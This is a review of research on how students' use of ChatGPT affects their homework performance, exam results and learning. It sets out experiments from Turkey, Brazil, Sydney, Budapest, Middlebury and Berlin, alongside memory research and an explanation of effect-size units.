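# Effects of students' use of ChatGPT on exam performance, learning and engagement

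## What the studies measure, and the terms they use

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language and writes essays, computer code and worked solutions on request. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and students began using it for coursework almost immediately. Researchers have since studied whether using it makes students learn more or less. Their findings often seem to contradict each other, in good part because the studies measure two different things.

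The studies measure either *assisted work*, which is homework, practice or essays that students do with the chatbot available, or performance on an *unassisted test*, which they take without it. Maya, an invented student in a first statistics course, would average 65 out of 100 on the weekly problem sets and score 60 on the final exam if she never used a chatbot. Instead, she pastes each problem into ChatGPT, reads the solution, finds that it makes sense, and hands it in. Her problem-set average rises to 90, but she scores 50 on the exam because she has to choose the formula for each question herself, which she never practiced. A study of her homework would correctly record a gain of 25 points, and a study of her exam would correctly record a loss of 10.

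Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) define performance as what an observer sees a learner do during a task, with any available support, and learning as a lasting change that the learner can retain and apply without help. Their example is cramming, which can help a student pass a test the next day but leave them remembering little a month later. They criticize research on chatbots for blurring the two, and cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that set out to measure "student learning" but reported a large gain in "academic performance". According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), nine of the 51 studies behind that estimate let students use ChatGPT during the assessment itself, 33 did not report whether they did, and nine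 clearly prohibited it.

The two measures have also diverged in real courses. FutureEd, an American education research center, describes a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues on mathematics problems. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in proctored exams but better on word problems they worked on unsupervised. Performance on graphing problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot, showed no such decline, which is evidence against a general decline in mathematical skill. The researchers could not establish that the students had used AI. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), by a team led by Patrick Bassner at the Technical University of Munich, reports that programming students' assisted work improved while their understanding did not.

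### How many students use chatbots, and for what

For *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 on behalf of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these students, 95 percent used AI in some way, and 94 percent had used it to help with assessed work, up from 89 percent a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept (61 percent), followed by summarizing an article (49 percent) and getting ideas for research (40 percent). A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work, and 12 percent had put AI text in directly, up from 3 percent in 2024.

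These figures are shares of students who have *ever* used AI in a given way, so a student who asked for one explanation counts the same as one who asks every night. The figures also depend on what students were willing to tell a pollster, which may well have lowered the last one. Producing better work made 47 percent of students more likely to use AI, by their own account, and 45 percent said the same of saving time. Nineteen percent gave "I learn more if I use AI" as a reason for using it, while 20 percent gave learning more without it as a reason for holding back.

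For other countries the main figures come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by company and university researchers, reports that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI said that one in three college-aged Americans used it regularly. US messages about classwork and homework peaked at more than 460 million a week, according to the company's back-to-school report, *Learning Never Stops* (2026), and people aged 18 to 21 sent about 30 percent of the messages in that analysis. OpenAI also found as many as 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves, and 58 percent of those included the user's own attempt at an answer. OpenAI sells the product, and it concedes that its homework analysis does not establish how often students are practicing productively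 and how often they just want a quick answer.

### Why doing the work matters for memory

Even if Maya understood the solutions she read, it matters that she did not write them. The best-established reason is the benefit of *retrieval practice*: recalling something from memory makes it easier to remember later. In the second of two experiments in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 undergraduates studied a short passage on a scientific topic. One group spent four study periods reading it, an average of 14 times in total. Another group read it three or four times in the first period, then spent the other three periods writing down whatever they could recall, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered 83 percent of the passage's ideas, and the students who had tested themselves remembered 71 percent. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40 percent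 and the self-tested students 61 percent. The rereaders had been more confident than the self-tested students that they would remember the passage.

Many later experiments found the same result. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* gives the usual size of the effect as 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations, a unit explained below, which is large for an effect in education. Retrieval is one of several "desirable difficulties", psychologists' term for conditions that make practice harder and slower but improve retention. *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* says decades of research have shown that learners' performance during instruction is an unreliable guide to what they will retain. A student who reads a chatbot's solution is in roughly the same position as one who rereads. The timing of a test therefore matters a good deal, since a quiz five minutes after the lesson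 could overstate how much she will remember later.

*Cognitive offloading* is the second mechanism. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) uses the term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to make out a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading usually helps with the immediate task, and the harm comes later. In the experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied a pattern too large to hold in mind, while the experimenters varied how much time participants lost by relying on the display instead of memory. The first experiment then gave them an unexpected memory test. More offloading was associated with better copying and poorer memory for what they had copied. Students can also offload judgment. Yan and colleagues describe undergraduates who had the chatbot check a draft against the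 marking criteria instead of doing it themselves, a habit that some researchers call "metacognitive laziness".

None of the memory experiments involved a chatbot. They give a reason Maya's exam mark could fall, but they don't show how far it would fall in a real course, where she also has lectures, a textbook and a week of revision.

### How a chatbot could raise learning instead

Offloading the right thing may help because, as Yan and colleagues note, it can free working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. A student who doesn't have to look up a technical term can give more attention to the argument that uses it, though this helps only if she does so.

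*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) separates a chatbot's effect on how long students work from its effect on how much they learn per hour. A chatbot that cuts homework from an hour to twenty minutes may lower learning even if students use those twenty minutes well. But it can also raise learning per hour by acting as a tutor on demand. A student stuck on a proof in the evening can ask about the line she doesn't understand, and ask again in different words, when she might otherwise have given up or carried the misunderstanding into next week's lecture. Quick feedback can also help, because she finds out that her answer is wrong while she still remembers how she arrived at it.

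OpenAI cites a review of 89 randomized studies that found consistent gains in reading and mathematics from human tutoring. But a good human tutor will refuse to do a student's homework, while ChatGPT, as most students use it, will do it. A study's results therefore depend heavily on which product it tested. An *ordinary chatbot* is a general one such as ChatGPT, with nothing added to make it teach. An *answer-withholding tutor* is a chatbot instructed to give hints and explanations instead of finished answers. Good results with such a tutor are weak evidence about the ordinary chatbot that students use at home.

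### Overreliance, frequent use and cheating

With an ordinary chatbot, the student decides what to ask for. *Delegation* means having the chatbot produce the answer or the text. *Explanation-seeking* means asking it to explain, give hints or comment while the student does the work. Contractor and Reyes call these "automation" and "augmentation", and other papers use different terms. Many students do both in a single sitting.

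Delegating work to ChatGPT doesn't necessarily reduce learning. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) distinguishes students who hand over surface tasks but keep the substantive thinking from students who outsource everything, including finding ideas and building the argument. A history student who has ChatGPT format her footnotes has probably skipped nothing the essay is meant to teach.

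*Overreliance* is the harmful case, in which a student uses the chatbot for work she needed to do herself to learn, and her unassisted performance suffers as a result. To test for it, researchers can give two similar groups the same exercises, let one use the chatbot, and examine both without it. If the chatbot group does worse on the skills its members used the chatbot for, they relied on it too much; if it does just as well, they did not, however many messages they sent. Under this definition, nobody can diagnose overreliance in a single student without knowing how she would have done otherwise. The claim that "overreliance lowers exam scores" also becomes true by definition, but how common overreliance is and which uses cause it remain open questions.

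Other authors define over-reliance differently. In the older research on decision aids that Hossain and Nawmi review, it means accepting a system's output despite its errors. That definition suits a doctor using a diagnostic program better than a student doing homework, because a student can copy correct answers all term and still fail the exam. It also covers fewer cases as the models improve. The definition in *RelianceScope* (2026) fits homework better, since it ties over-reliance to learners losing agency over their learning and engaging ineffectively with the material, though researchers cannot detect either from an exam score alone.

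Hossain and Nawmi argue that because nearly all students now use AI, asking whether a student uses it no longer distinguishes students who evaluate its output from those who submit it unread. Counting messages does not reliably distinguish them either. One student may ask for explanations every day and do well, while another delegates only the assignment that taught the method needed for the exam.

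Cheating means breaking a rule, and the rules vary from course to course. Students also disagree about what is acceptable. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 58 percent considered it acceptable to have AI explain concepts for assessed work, and 15 percent considered it acceptable to paste in its text. Whether a use counts as cheating does not determine how much a student learns, because she can learn nothing from delegating work with her teacher's permission, or learn a great deal by breaking a ban to ask why her proof fails.

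*Engagement* covers both what students put into a course (attendance, time, exercises attempted, persistence) and how they feel about it. One can change without the other, so a claim that chatbots "raise engagement" means little unless the reader knows what was measured. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI reported 11 percent more enjoyment but spent no more time learning than the others.

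### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Studies report their results in three units, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that one group averages 50 points on an exam and another averages 45. The loss is 5 points. As a share of the first group's mean it is 5/50, or 10 percent. The third unit is the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

effect in SD = difference between the two means ÷ SD of the scores

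If the standard deviation (SD) is 20 points, a 5-point loss is 0.25 SD. If scores are closer together and the SD is 10, the same loss is 0.5 SD. Assuming bell-shaped scores, a student in the middle of the class would drop to about the 40th percentile in the first case and about the 31st in the second. Researchers like SDs because they allow rough comparisons between tests with different scales. Percentages suit headlines better, but readers often mistake them for points. For instance, the 17 percent loss that OpenAI quotes from a school experiment in Turkey is 17 percent of the comparison group's average score, not 17 points.

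Even within one study, the choice of unit can change how much an advantage appears to shrink over time. Contractor and Reyes let some of their 211 undergraduates use AI, with an account for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. On an unassisted test immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 points above the comparison group's mean of 56.3, which is 13 percent or 0.28 SD. A week later they scored 3.9 points above a mean of 50.0, which is 8 percent or 0.21 SD. The advantage nearly halved in points but shrank by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

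Those figures measure the *effect of access*, which is the difference between students randomly allowed to use the chatbot and those not allowed to, whether or not they used it. Only about 70 percent of the students with permission used it. If permission alone changed nothing for the rest, the whole 7.2 points came from the users, and the *effect on users* was about 7.2/0.7, or 10 points. Comparing users with non-users would not reliably measure this effect, because the two groups may have differed to begin with.

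### Four readings of the evidence

Some researchers conclude that open access to an ordinary chatbot lowers exam performance because students hand over the work they would have learned from. Others conclude that access helps students learn because they gain more from explanations on demand than they lose by delegating work. A third group thinks the average effect is misleading because delegating work harms learning while seeking explanations helps it. Skeptics say most of the studies are too short, or too vague about what they measured, to support any conclusion yet.

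## The case that open access to ChatGPT lowers exam performance

People who hold this view doubt that most students will be disciplined when left alone with ChatGPT, though they accept that a disciplined student could learn a lot from it. They argue that people tend to avoid mental effort when they can, so a class with open access will let the chatbot do much of its practice and will score worse, on average, in an exam where the chatbot is banned. FutureEd quotes Alp Sungu, a Wharton School professor who helped run the best-known experiment on the question: "Students use AI as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning".

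Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, an essay for the magazine Education Next, argues that any harm from chatbots reaches nearly all students, because they use them often and mostly out of adults' sight. Few students used older educational software properly, and its good results often came from the 5 percent who did. With chatbots, Riley writes, "'Dosage' is not an issue." He thinks poorly of most research on the subject, calling the field "a mess," and relies mainly on a 2026 study of about 27,000 Chinese secondary students.

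Widespread use of AI doesn't mean that most students delegate their work to it, though. In Stephenson and Armstrong's UK survey, five times as many students had asked AI to explain a concept as had pasted its text into assessed work. Supporting Riley's argument requires evidence of what students do with a chatbot when they are free to take the answer from it, and what they can do afterwards without it.

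### The Turkish school experiment

The main evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a test of two chatbots at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper in 2025; an earlier version was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

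In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The students then practiced on a set of exercises and finally took an exam without books or laptops. The teachers had written a very similar practice problem for each exam problem, so students who had worked through the practice had already met the ideas they needed. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' final grades.

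The classes differed only in how they practiced. The school places students in classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes practiced with their textbook and notes. Others also had laptops running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which was instructed to tutor students and do what they asked. It was in effect an ordinary chatbot and usually gave the solution to any student who wanted it. The remaining classes had a tutor built on the same model that withheld answers. Its instructions included the correct answer to each problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

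The textbook classes averaged 28.4 out of 100 in practice and 32.1 on the exam. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points (48 percent) and the tutor by 36.1 points (127 percent). On the exam, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points below the textbook classes, which is the widely quoted 17 percent loss, or about 0.2 SD. Students with the tutor scored 0.4 points below, a difference that could easily be chance, so there was no detectable extra learning on the exam despite their large gain in practice.

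These are the effects of assigning classes access to the chatbot, whether or not they used it. Bastani and colleagues kept every class in its original group, even for the five class sessions that took place without it because, for example, the laptops came late or the teacher forgot.

The estimated loss of 17 percent is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 to 30 percent. It comes from a model that adjusts for earlier grades, teachers and graders. A simple comparison of averages, which the researchers had preregistered, shows a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. But every estimate they report shows a loss, and the loss was no larger for students with weaker earlier grades.

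The students took no test before practicing, so the experiment cannot show that they knew less afterward than before. More likely, they learned less from practicing with the chatbot than they would have with a textbook.

### What the students typed

Bastani and colleagues classified the first message each student sent about each problem. In the first session with the ordinary chatbot, 38 percent of these messages just repeated the question, 29 percent asked for the answer, and 8 percent asked for help. By the fourth session, 36 percent asked for the answer. At first, students with the tutor also mostly repeated the question, but by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempt at the answer (24 percent), presumably because they had learned that asking for the solution did not work.

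The answers students asked for were often wrong. A typical practice problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The researchers asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 problems, and it was right 51 percent of the time. It used a wrong method 42 percent of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic error 8 percent of the time.

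The chatbot's mistakes make it possible to check for copying. A student who reads a solution before handing it in has a good chance of catching an arithmetic mistake, though she may well miss a wrong method. But arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, so it seems that many students handed in whatever the chatbot gave them.

Perhaps, then, the students did badly on the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong mathematics. Bastani and colleagues think not, because they found no reliable sign that wrong methods in practice lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Their estimates leave more room for this explanation than they suggest. The pieces add up roughly as follows, in points out of 100:

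exam loss ≈ 3.5 + (2.9 × 0.42) + (9.9 × 0.08) ≈ 5.5

The 3.5 is the estimated loss with a chatbot that never makes a mistake. The other two terms are the extra losses associated with wrong methods and arithmetic slips, each multiplied by how often that type of error occurred. About a third of the total loss is associated with the chatbot's mistakes. None of the three estimates is clearly different from zero on its own, so the experiment can't reliably separate the harm of skipped practice from the harm of bad answers.

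The comparison between the two chatbots has the same problem. The tutor withheld answers but also had the correct ones to work from, and either difference could explain why its users did better on the exam. Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* reports that the researchers expect well-designed AI tutors to help, but object to giving students a chatbot that provides solutions.

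### Two experiments with delayed tests

The Turkish students took their exam minutes after practicing, but *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after 45 days. In November 2024 Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 more or less as they liked. The others could use only notes, libraries and ordinary web search. In January he invited them all to a session without telling them its purpose, and the 85 who came answered 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5 percent right and the others 68.5 percent, a gap of 0.68 SD.

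The ChatGPT group also reported studying far less, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusts for this, the gap in scores shrinks from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65, and he concludes that ChatGPT does harm beyond reducing study time. That inference is shaky because the hours are the students' own estimates, and the test statistic he reports for the difference in hours is less than half of what his published averages and standard deviations imply. In any case, students probably studied less because they had ChatGPT, which makes the lost hours part of its effect.

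A bigger worry is that Barcaui assigned each student one topic to prepare but tested everyone on all the topics. He doesn't make clear whether students also studied the other topics. If they didn't, many of the questions covered material they had met only in classmates' talks, if at all, and it is hard to see how the way a student prepared her own talk could shift her whole score by 11 points. He also reports that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he gave no test at the start, and his forgetting curves assume that both groups began at 100 percent.

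Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students twice and found no difference in forgetting. With two colleagues at the University of New South Wales, they gave computer science students 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C. One group used ChatGPT running GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, and the other used Google with its AI features switched off. Among the 55 students in the analysis, the ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the problems and the Google group 69 percent. Everyone then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the Google group 53 percent. When they answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent. The gap therefore opened while the students were working on the problems. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on them, an average of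 16 minutes against 24.

It is less clear how much this would matter in an exam. Some of the questions covered general programming concepts, but others covered details of the code that students had handed in. When asked for a line of that code right after the session, 85 percent of the Google group and 48 percent of the ChatGPT group recalled it accurately. A student who pasted in a solution never wrote the line, and forgetting it may not affect her exam performance. In an exam she would have to write a new program, which the researchers didn't test. They also cite an earlier experiment with beginners in Python, in which AI help raised coding scores and had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

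The averages also combine students who used ChatGPT differently. Of the 29 with access, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote their own code and used the chatbot to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar had not planned to compare these groups and leave that to future experiments. Another student asked for hints and questions instead of solutions. The exchange repeated itself without making progress, and the student ran out of time on the second problem.

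People often cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab for the same view. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest neural connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays, and remembered them poorly. A published critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), objects that the sample was too small for so many comparisons. It also faults the analysis of the brain recordings and points out that the study reports one result, on how accurately participants quoted their essays, in opposite directions in two places. Weaker brain activity is roughly what one would expect when a machine does part of the writing, and it is little evidence of how students would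 perform on exams.

### A course that allowed AI in the exam

In all of these experiments, students took the test without the chatbot. In *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, Benedek and Sziklai (2025) asked what students learn when they expect to have it in the exam too. They teach operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, at Corvinus University of Budapest, and their open-book exams had allowed AI for some time. In 2024 a student handed in solutions to his own exercises along with other students' exercises and a good deal of gibberish. He had given the chatbot the whole program that generated the exam sheets and copied out the result without reading it.

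In spring 2025, Benedek and Sziklai randomly divided the students in the course into two groups. One group could use any AI tool in class and in exams, and the other could use none. After each test, the group with the lower average received extra points to make up the difference. The main measurement was a paper test of 50 true-or-false questions, which both groups took without devices just before the final exam. Benedek and Sziklai predicted that the group without AI would do better on it.

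The students hated the experiment. Some went to the press, and one wrote to the state secretary for higher education. One student complained that no bonus points could make up for the extra hours of study while the other group finished in minutes. Benedek and Sziklai point out that this student assumed classmates with AI would use it to do the work for them. A week before the exam period, the university gave in and allowed everyone to use AI in the final exam.

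The paper test went ahead, and the AI group averaged 30.1 correct answers to the other group's 27.7. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what had been predicted. The result is hard to interpret because the late change of rules suddenly gave students who had expected to take the final exam without help much less reason to study.

Benedek and Sziklai nevertheless conclude that uncontrolled AI use substantially reduces knowledge, because both groups' scores were close to what guessing would produce. A student who knows k of the 50 answers and guesses the rest will average k + (50 − k)/2. By that formula, the AI group knew about 10 answers and the other group about 5. They argue that nobody could pass in earlier years without knowing half the material, so knowledge must have fallen by at least 20 percentage points.

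This doesn't follow, because earlier students never took the paper test and there is no previous score to compare. The test was worth 10 points out of 100, and a student could skip it and still get a top grade, so many may not have bothered to revise for it. Exams in previous years had also allowed AI, so passing them did not prove that a student knew half the material. The experience in Budapest makes it plausible that students stop studying when they expect to have a chatbot in the exam, but the experiment didn't measure how much they would have learned otherwise.

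### From these experiments to ordinary study

| Experiment | Data and model | Comparison group had | Test without chatbot | Chatbot group vs. comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (ordinary chatbot) | Autumn 2023, GPT-4 | Textbook and notes, in class | Right after practice | 17 percent lower |
| Barcaui | November 2024 to January 2025, GPT-4 | Any source except AI | After 45 days, unannounced | 57.5 vs. 68.5 percent |
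| Bergh and Vassar | Published 2026, GPT-4.5 | Google without AI | At once and after 48 hours | 39 vs. 52 percent at 48 hours |
| Benedek and Sziklai | Spring 2025, students' choice of tools | Same course, no AI until the final exam | End of semester | 30.1 vs. 27.7 out of 50 |

The Turkish result is the strongest of the four, because the experiment was large and tested the skills that the students had just practiced. But the 17 percent drop was on short exams at the end of single sessions, not in a course grade or on a final exam covering a whole semester. A student who delegates one problem set in five to ChatGPT would presumably lose much less than that on a final exam, and one who delegates everything might lose more.

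None of the experiments gave students a normal chance to catch up before they were tested. In Turkey there was no time to study between practice and exam, and Barcaui's students didn't know that a test was coming. In an ordinary course, a student who copied her homework in October can find out in December that she doesn't understand it and spend a week studying it. Revision could close much of the gap if she does it herself. On the other hand, an immediate exam may understate the loss, as the early test did for the rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment.

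The comparison groups also had better alternatives to ChatGPT than many students have at home. In Turkey, the students without a chatbot practiced in a supervised classroom, with their books open and a grade at stake. A student working alone at home might otherwise copy from a friend or leave the problem blank, in which case she would lose little by using ChatGPT. But a chatbot can also reduce the time students spend studying at home. The classroom sessions kept everyone in the room for the full period, so the experiment could not measure much of that loss. The shorter working times in Brazil and Sydney suggest that it could be considerable.

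Finally, the models studied are old. Current models solve problems like the Turkish exercises correctly almost every time, which would remove whatever part of the loss came from wrong answers. Correct solutions are also better examples, if students study them. But the Turkish students copied from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and a reliable one gives them even less reason to try the problem first. Benedek and Sziklai saw this in their own course. In 2022–23, when the models could not yet do the work, only a few students experimented with them. By spring 2025, the models could practically guarantee a pass, and nearly everyone used them.

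## The case that access to an ordinary chatbot helps students learn

Supporters of open access to chatbots think that, across a whole class, students gain more from explanations on demand than they lose by having the chatbot do their work. They expect students with a chatbot to learn more in the same amount of time, and to still know more when they no longer have it.

This claim is only about how much students learn per hour of work, so someone could accept it and still think that ChatGPT has been bad for homework because students spend fewer hours on it.

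Few experiments test the claim cleanly. Contractor and Reyes point out that many researchers tested chatbots they had customized for teaching, or compared AI with a special treatment instead of ordinary study. Others let students decide how long to work, which makes it hard to separate how much they learned per hour from how many hours they worked. Contractor and Reyes designed their own experiment to avoid these problems, and it is the best evidence for this view.

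### The Middlebury experiment

The experiment took place in spring 2025 at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont. Each of the 211 students drew one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Starting from a short introductory text, they had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. In one computer lab, students could use any AI tool, and a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o was already open in the browser. In a second lab, they had Google, Wikipedia and the library's website but no AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help.

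About a week later, nearly all of them came back, answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, this time with no resources. They hadn't known that more tests were coming, and none reported studying for them. Every correct answer and every point for essay quality earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes, so students had a reason to learn the material as well as to hand in a good essay.

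The comparison group's score rose from 30.6 to 56.3 percent during the session, a gain of 25.7 points. Access to the chatbot raised the immediate score by a further 7.2 points (0.28 SD), which is a little more than a quarter of that gain, or about a third of a question on a five-question test.

The gain of 3.9 points a week later (0.21 SD) is less certain. If access made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), which is above the usual cutoff of 5. The two estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the advantage shrank during the week.

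The essays give a second measure. Graders rated the first essays 0.34 SD higher when students had access to ChatGPT, but those essays were assisted work. A detector flagged 7 percent of the comparison group's text as AI-written, and access raised that share by 22 percentage points. The second essays are better evidence of learning because students wrote them alone. Contractor and Reyes averaged scores from a language model and from human graders who didn't know which group each student had been in. On a ten-point scale, students who had previously had access scored 0.33 points above a mean of 4.5 (0.24 SD, p = 0.083). Their largest gain was in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD), and it was unlikely to be due to chance.

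The students who had ChatGPT did better on both the unaided test and the unaided essay, though each overall result is a little too weak to be convincing on its own. Both results also come from the same students, so if chance had put more able students in the ChatGPT group, it would have raised both scores. There is no obvious sign that this happened, since the two groups had almost identical college grades.

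The estimates also changed between drafts. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 6.7 points immediately and 5.1 points a week later, so about three quarters of the advantage remained, compared with just over half in the October version. The July draft also found little improvement in the first essays, while the October version found a clear one. Both drafts cover the same students, so the differences presumably come from the analysis, and the exact size of the one-week gain is uncertain.

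Cheating accounts for part of the immediate result. The first test banned all help, but students from the lab with AI broke that rule more often. Proctors caught about 3 percent of the comparison group and between 8 and 9 percent of the others. When Contractor and Reyes asked students about it a week later, 1 percent of the comparison group and roughly 11 percent of the others admitted to it. To estimate the damage, they multiplied the extra rule-breaking by the amount by which rule-breakers outscored everyone else:

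- caught by proctors: 0.056 × 22.1 = 1.2 points
- admitted by students: 0.096 × 16.4 = 1.6 points

That is 17 to 22 percent of the 7.2-point gain. Excluding every student who admitted breaking the rules nearly halves the effect, from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. This correction is crude, since students who confess may differ from the rest in other ways, but it suggests that the true share could be higher than 22 percent. Proctors and students both reported no rule-breaking in the second session, so the one-week results, though less precise than the immediate ones, are less likely to be distorted by it.

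### From permission to use

All of these figures are effects of access. As explained earlier, dividing the 7.2 points by the 70 percent of students who used ChatGPT gives an effect on users of about 10 points. After a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups, the account logs put that share at 66 percent, which makes the effect slightly larger:

effect on users = 7.2 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 10.9 points

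Contractor and Reyes, working in one step and with their own adjustments, estimate the effect on users at 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD. For the test a week later, they estimate it at 5.5 points, or 0.30 SD.

These estimates assume that permission alone had no effect on students who never opened the account. This assumption is reasonable here but can't be tested directly. It could fail if, for example, some students relaxed because help was available but never asked for it.

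The effect of access is the better guide to what a change of policy would do, because a college can permit ChatGPT but can't make students use it. The effect on users is closer to what a student wants to know when deciding whether to use it. But that effect describes students who use ChatGPT when allowed, and at Middlebury those were disproportionately people who already used AI often for their studies. The students who abstained might have gained less, or nothing, if someone had pushed them to use it.

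### How tutoring and delegation pull against each other

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a simple economic model in which a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay, which is better the more she knows. She works both because she values knowing the subject and because she wants a good essay.

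A chatbot affects her in two ways. As a tutor, it increases what she learns from each bit of reading, and because reading now pays better, she does more of it. But if she has the chatbot write the essay, her own work no longer makes the essay any better. One of her two reasons to work has gone, and she puts less effort into reading as well as writing. She then also gets less out of the tutor, because she is doing less of the reading that it would have helped with. The overall effect on what she learns is:

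gain from tutoring − learning lost by delegating − tutoring gain lost by delegating

Contractor and Reyes illustrate their model with every quantity set to 1. At those values, a student without a chatbot acquires 5 units of knowledge. With a chatbot that makes her reading one and a half times as productive, she acquires 7.5 units if she still writes the essay herself, but only 3.25 if she delegates it. If she delegates the essay, the chatbot would have to double the productivity of her reading for her to learn as much as she would without it. These numbers depend on assumptions chosen for convenience and don't indicate the size of real effects.

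In the model, a student may also delegate an essay that she would write better than the chatbot would, because delegating saves her effort. The more she values knowing the material, the less likely she is to delegate. Contractor and Reyes note that before chatbots, students who cared only about their grades still learned, because they had to read and write to earn them.

On this account, students at Middlebury gained because the benefit of tutoring outweighed the harm of delegation for that group, task and set of rewards. More than half of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain something, and 29 percent asked it to draft text. The few who only delegated no longer had an advantage a week later. The same chatbot could lower the average result for a different mix of students, or with homework they are never tested on.

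The way students spent their time fits the model. With access, the share of time they spent writing fell 5.3 percentage points from 53.4 percent, and the share they spent reading and searching rose 4.4 points from 44.5 percent. In a session of about 33 minutes, that is only a minute and a half of extra reading. Even if all of the comparison group's learning came from its 14 or 15 minutes of reading, another minute and a half at the same rate would have added less than 3 points to the test score. Most of the 7.2-point gain must have come from something else, and the obvious candidates are better explanations and the cheating. The fit is only weak confirmation of the model, though, because Contractor and Reyes built it to account for these same results.

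The model's prediction for the chatbots of late 2026 is unclear. They explain things better than GPT-4o did, which should increase the gain from tutoring and give students more reason to do their own work. But they also write better essays, which makes it more tempting for students to hand their work over to them.

### Studying with nothing to delegate

If the model is right, the gains should be most reliable when students want to learn something and have no assignment to hand over to the chatbot. Several experiments come close to that situation.

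In February 2025, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, 2025). One group had only the text. A second also had a chat window beside it, with a tutor based on GPT-4 that looked up relevant passages in the textbook before replying. A third group got the same tutor after ten minutes of reading without it. The tutor was more specialized than an ordinary chatbot, but it did not withhold answers, and students could ask it whatever they liked.

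All the students then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Those who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher, or about 9 percent, than those who had only the text. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fischer and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they expected students with free access to lean on the tutor too early and thought ten minutes of compulsory reading would prevent this. But the students with free access read for almost six minutes on average before typing anything, and asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they got access, then fewer and fewer. The researchers' explanation is that these students accumulated confusions during the delay instead of clearing them up one at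 a time. This is plausible, but the difference between the two tutor groups just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066), so the evidence that free access beats delayed access is weaker than the evidence that it beats the textbook alone.

The tutor was also compared with a weak alternative. Students with only the text couldn't search the web or even take notes, so some of the tutor's advantage may have come from having any second source. At Middlebury, by contrast, the comparison group could use Google.

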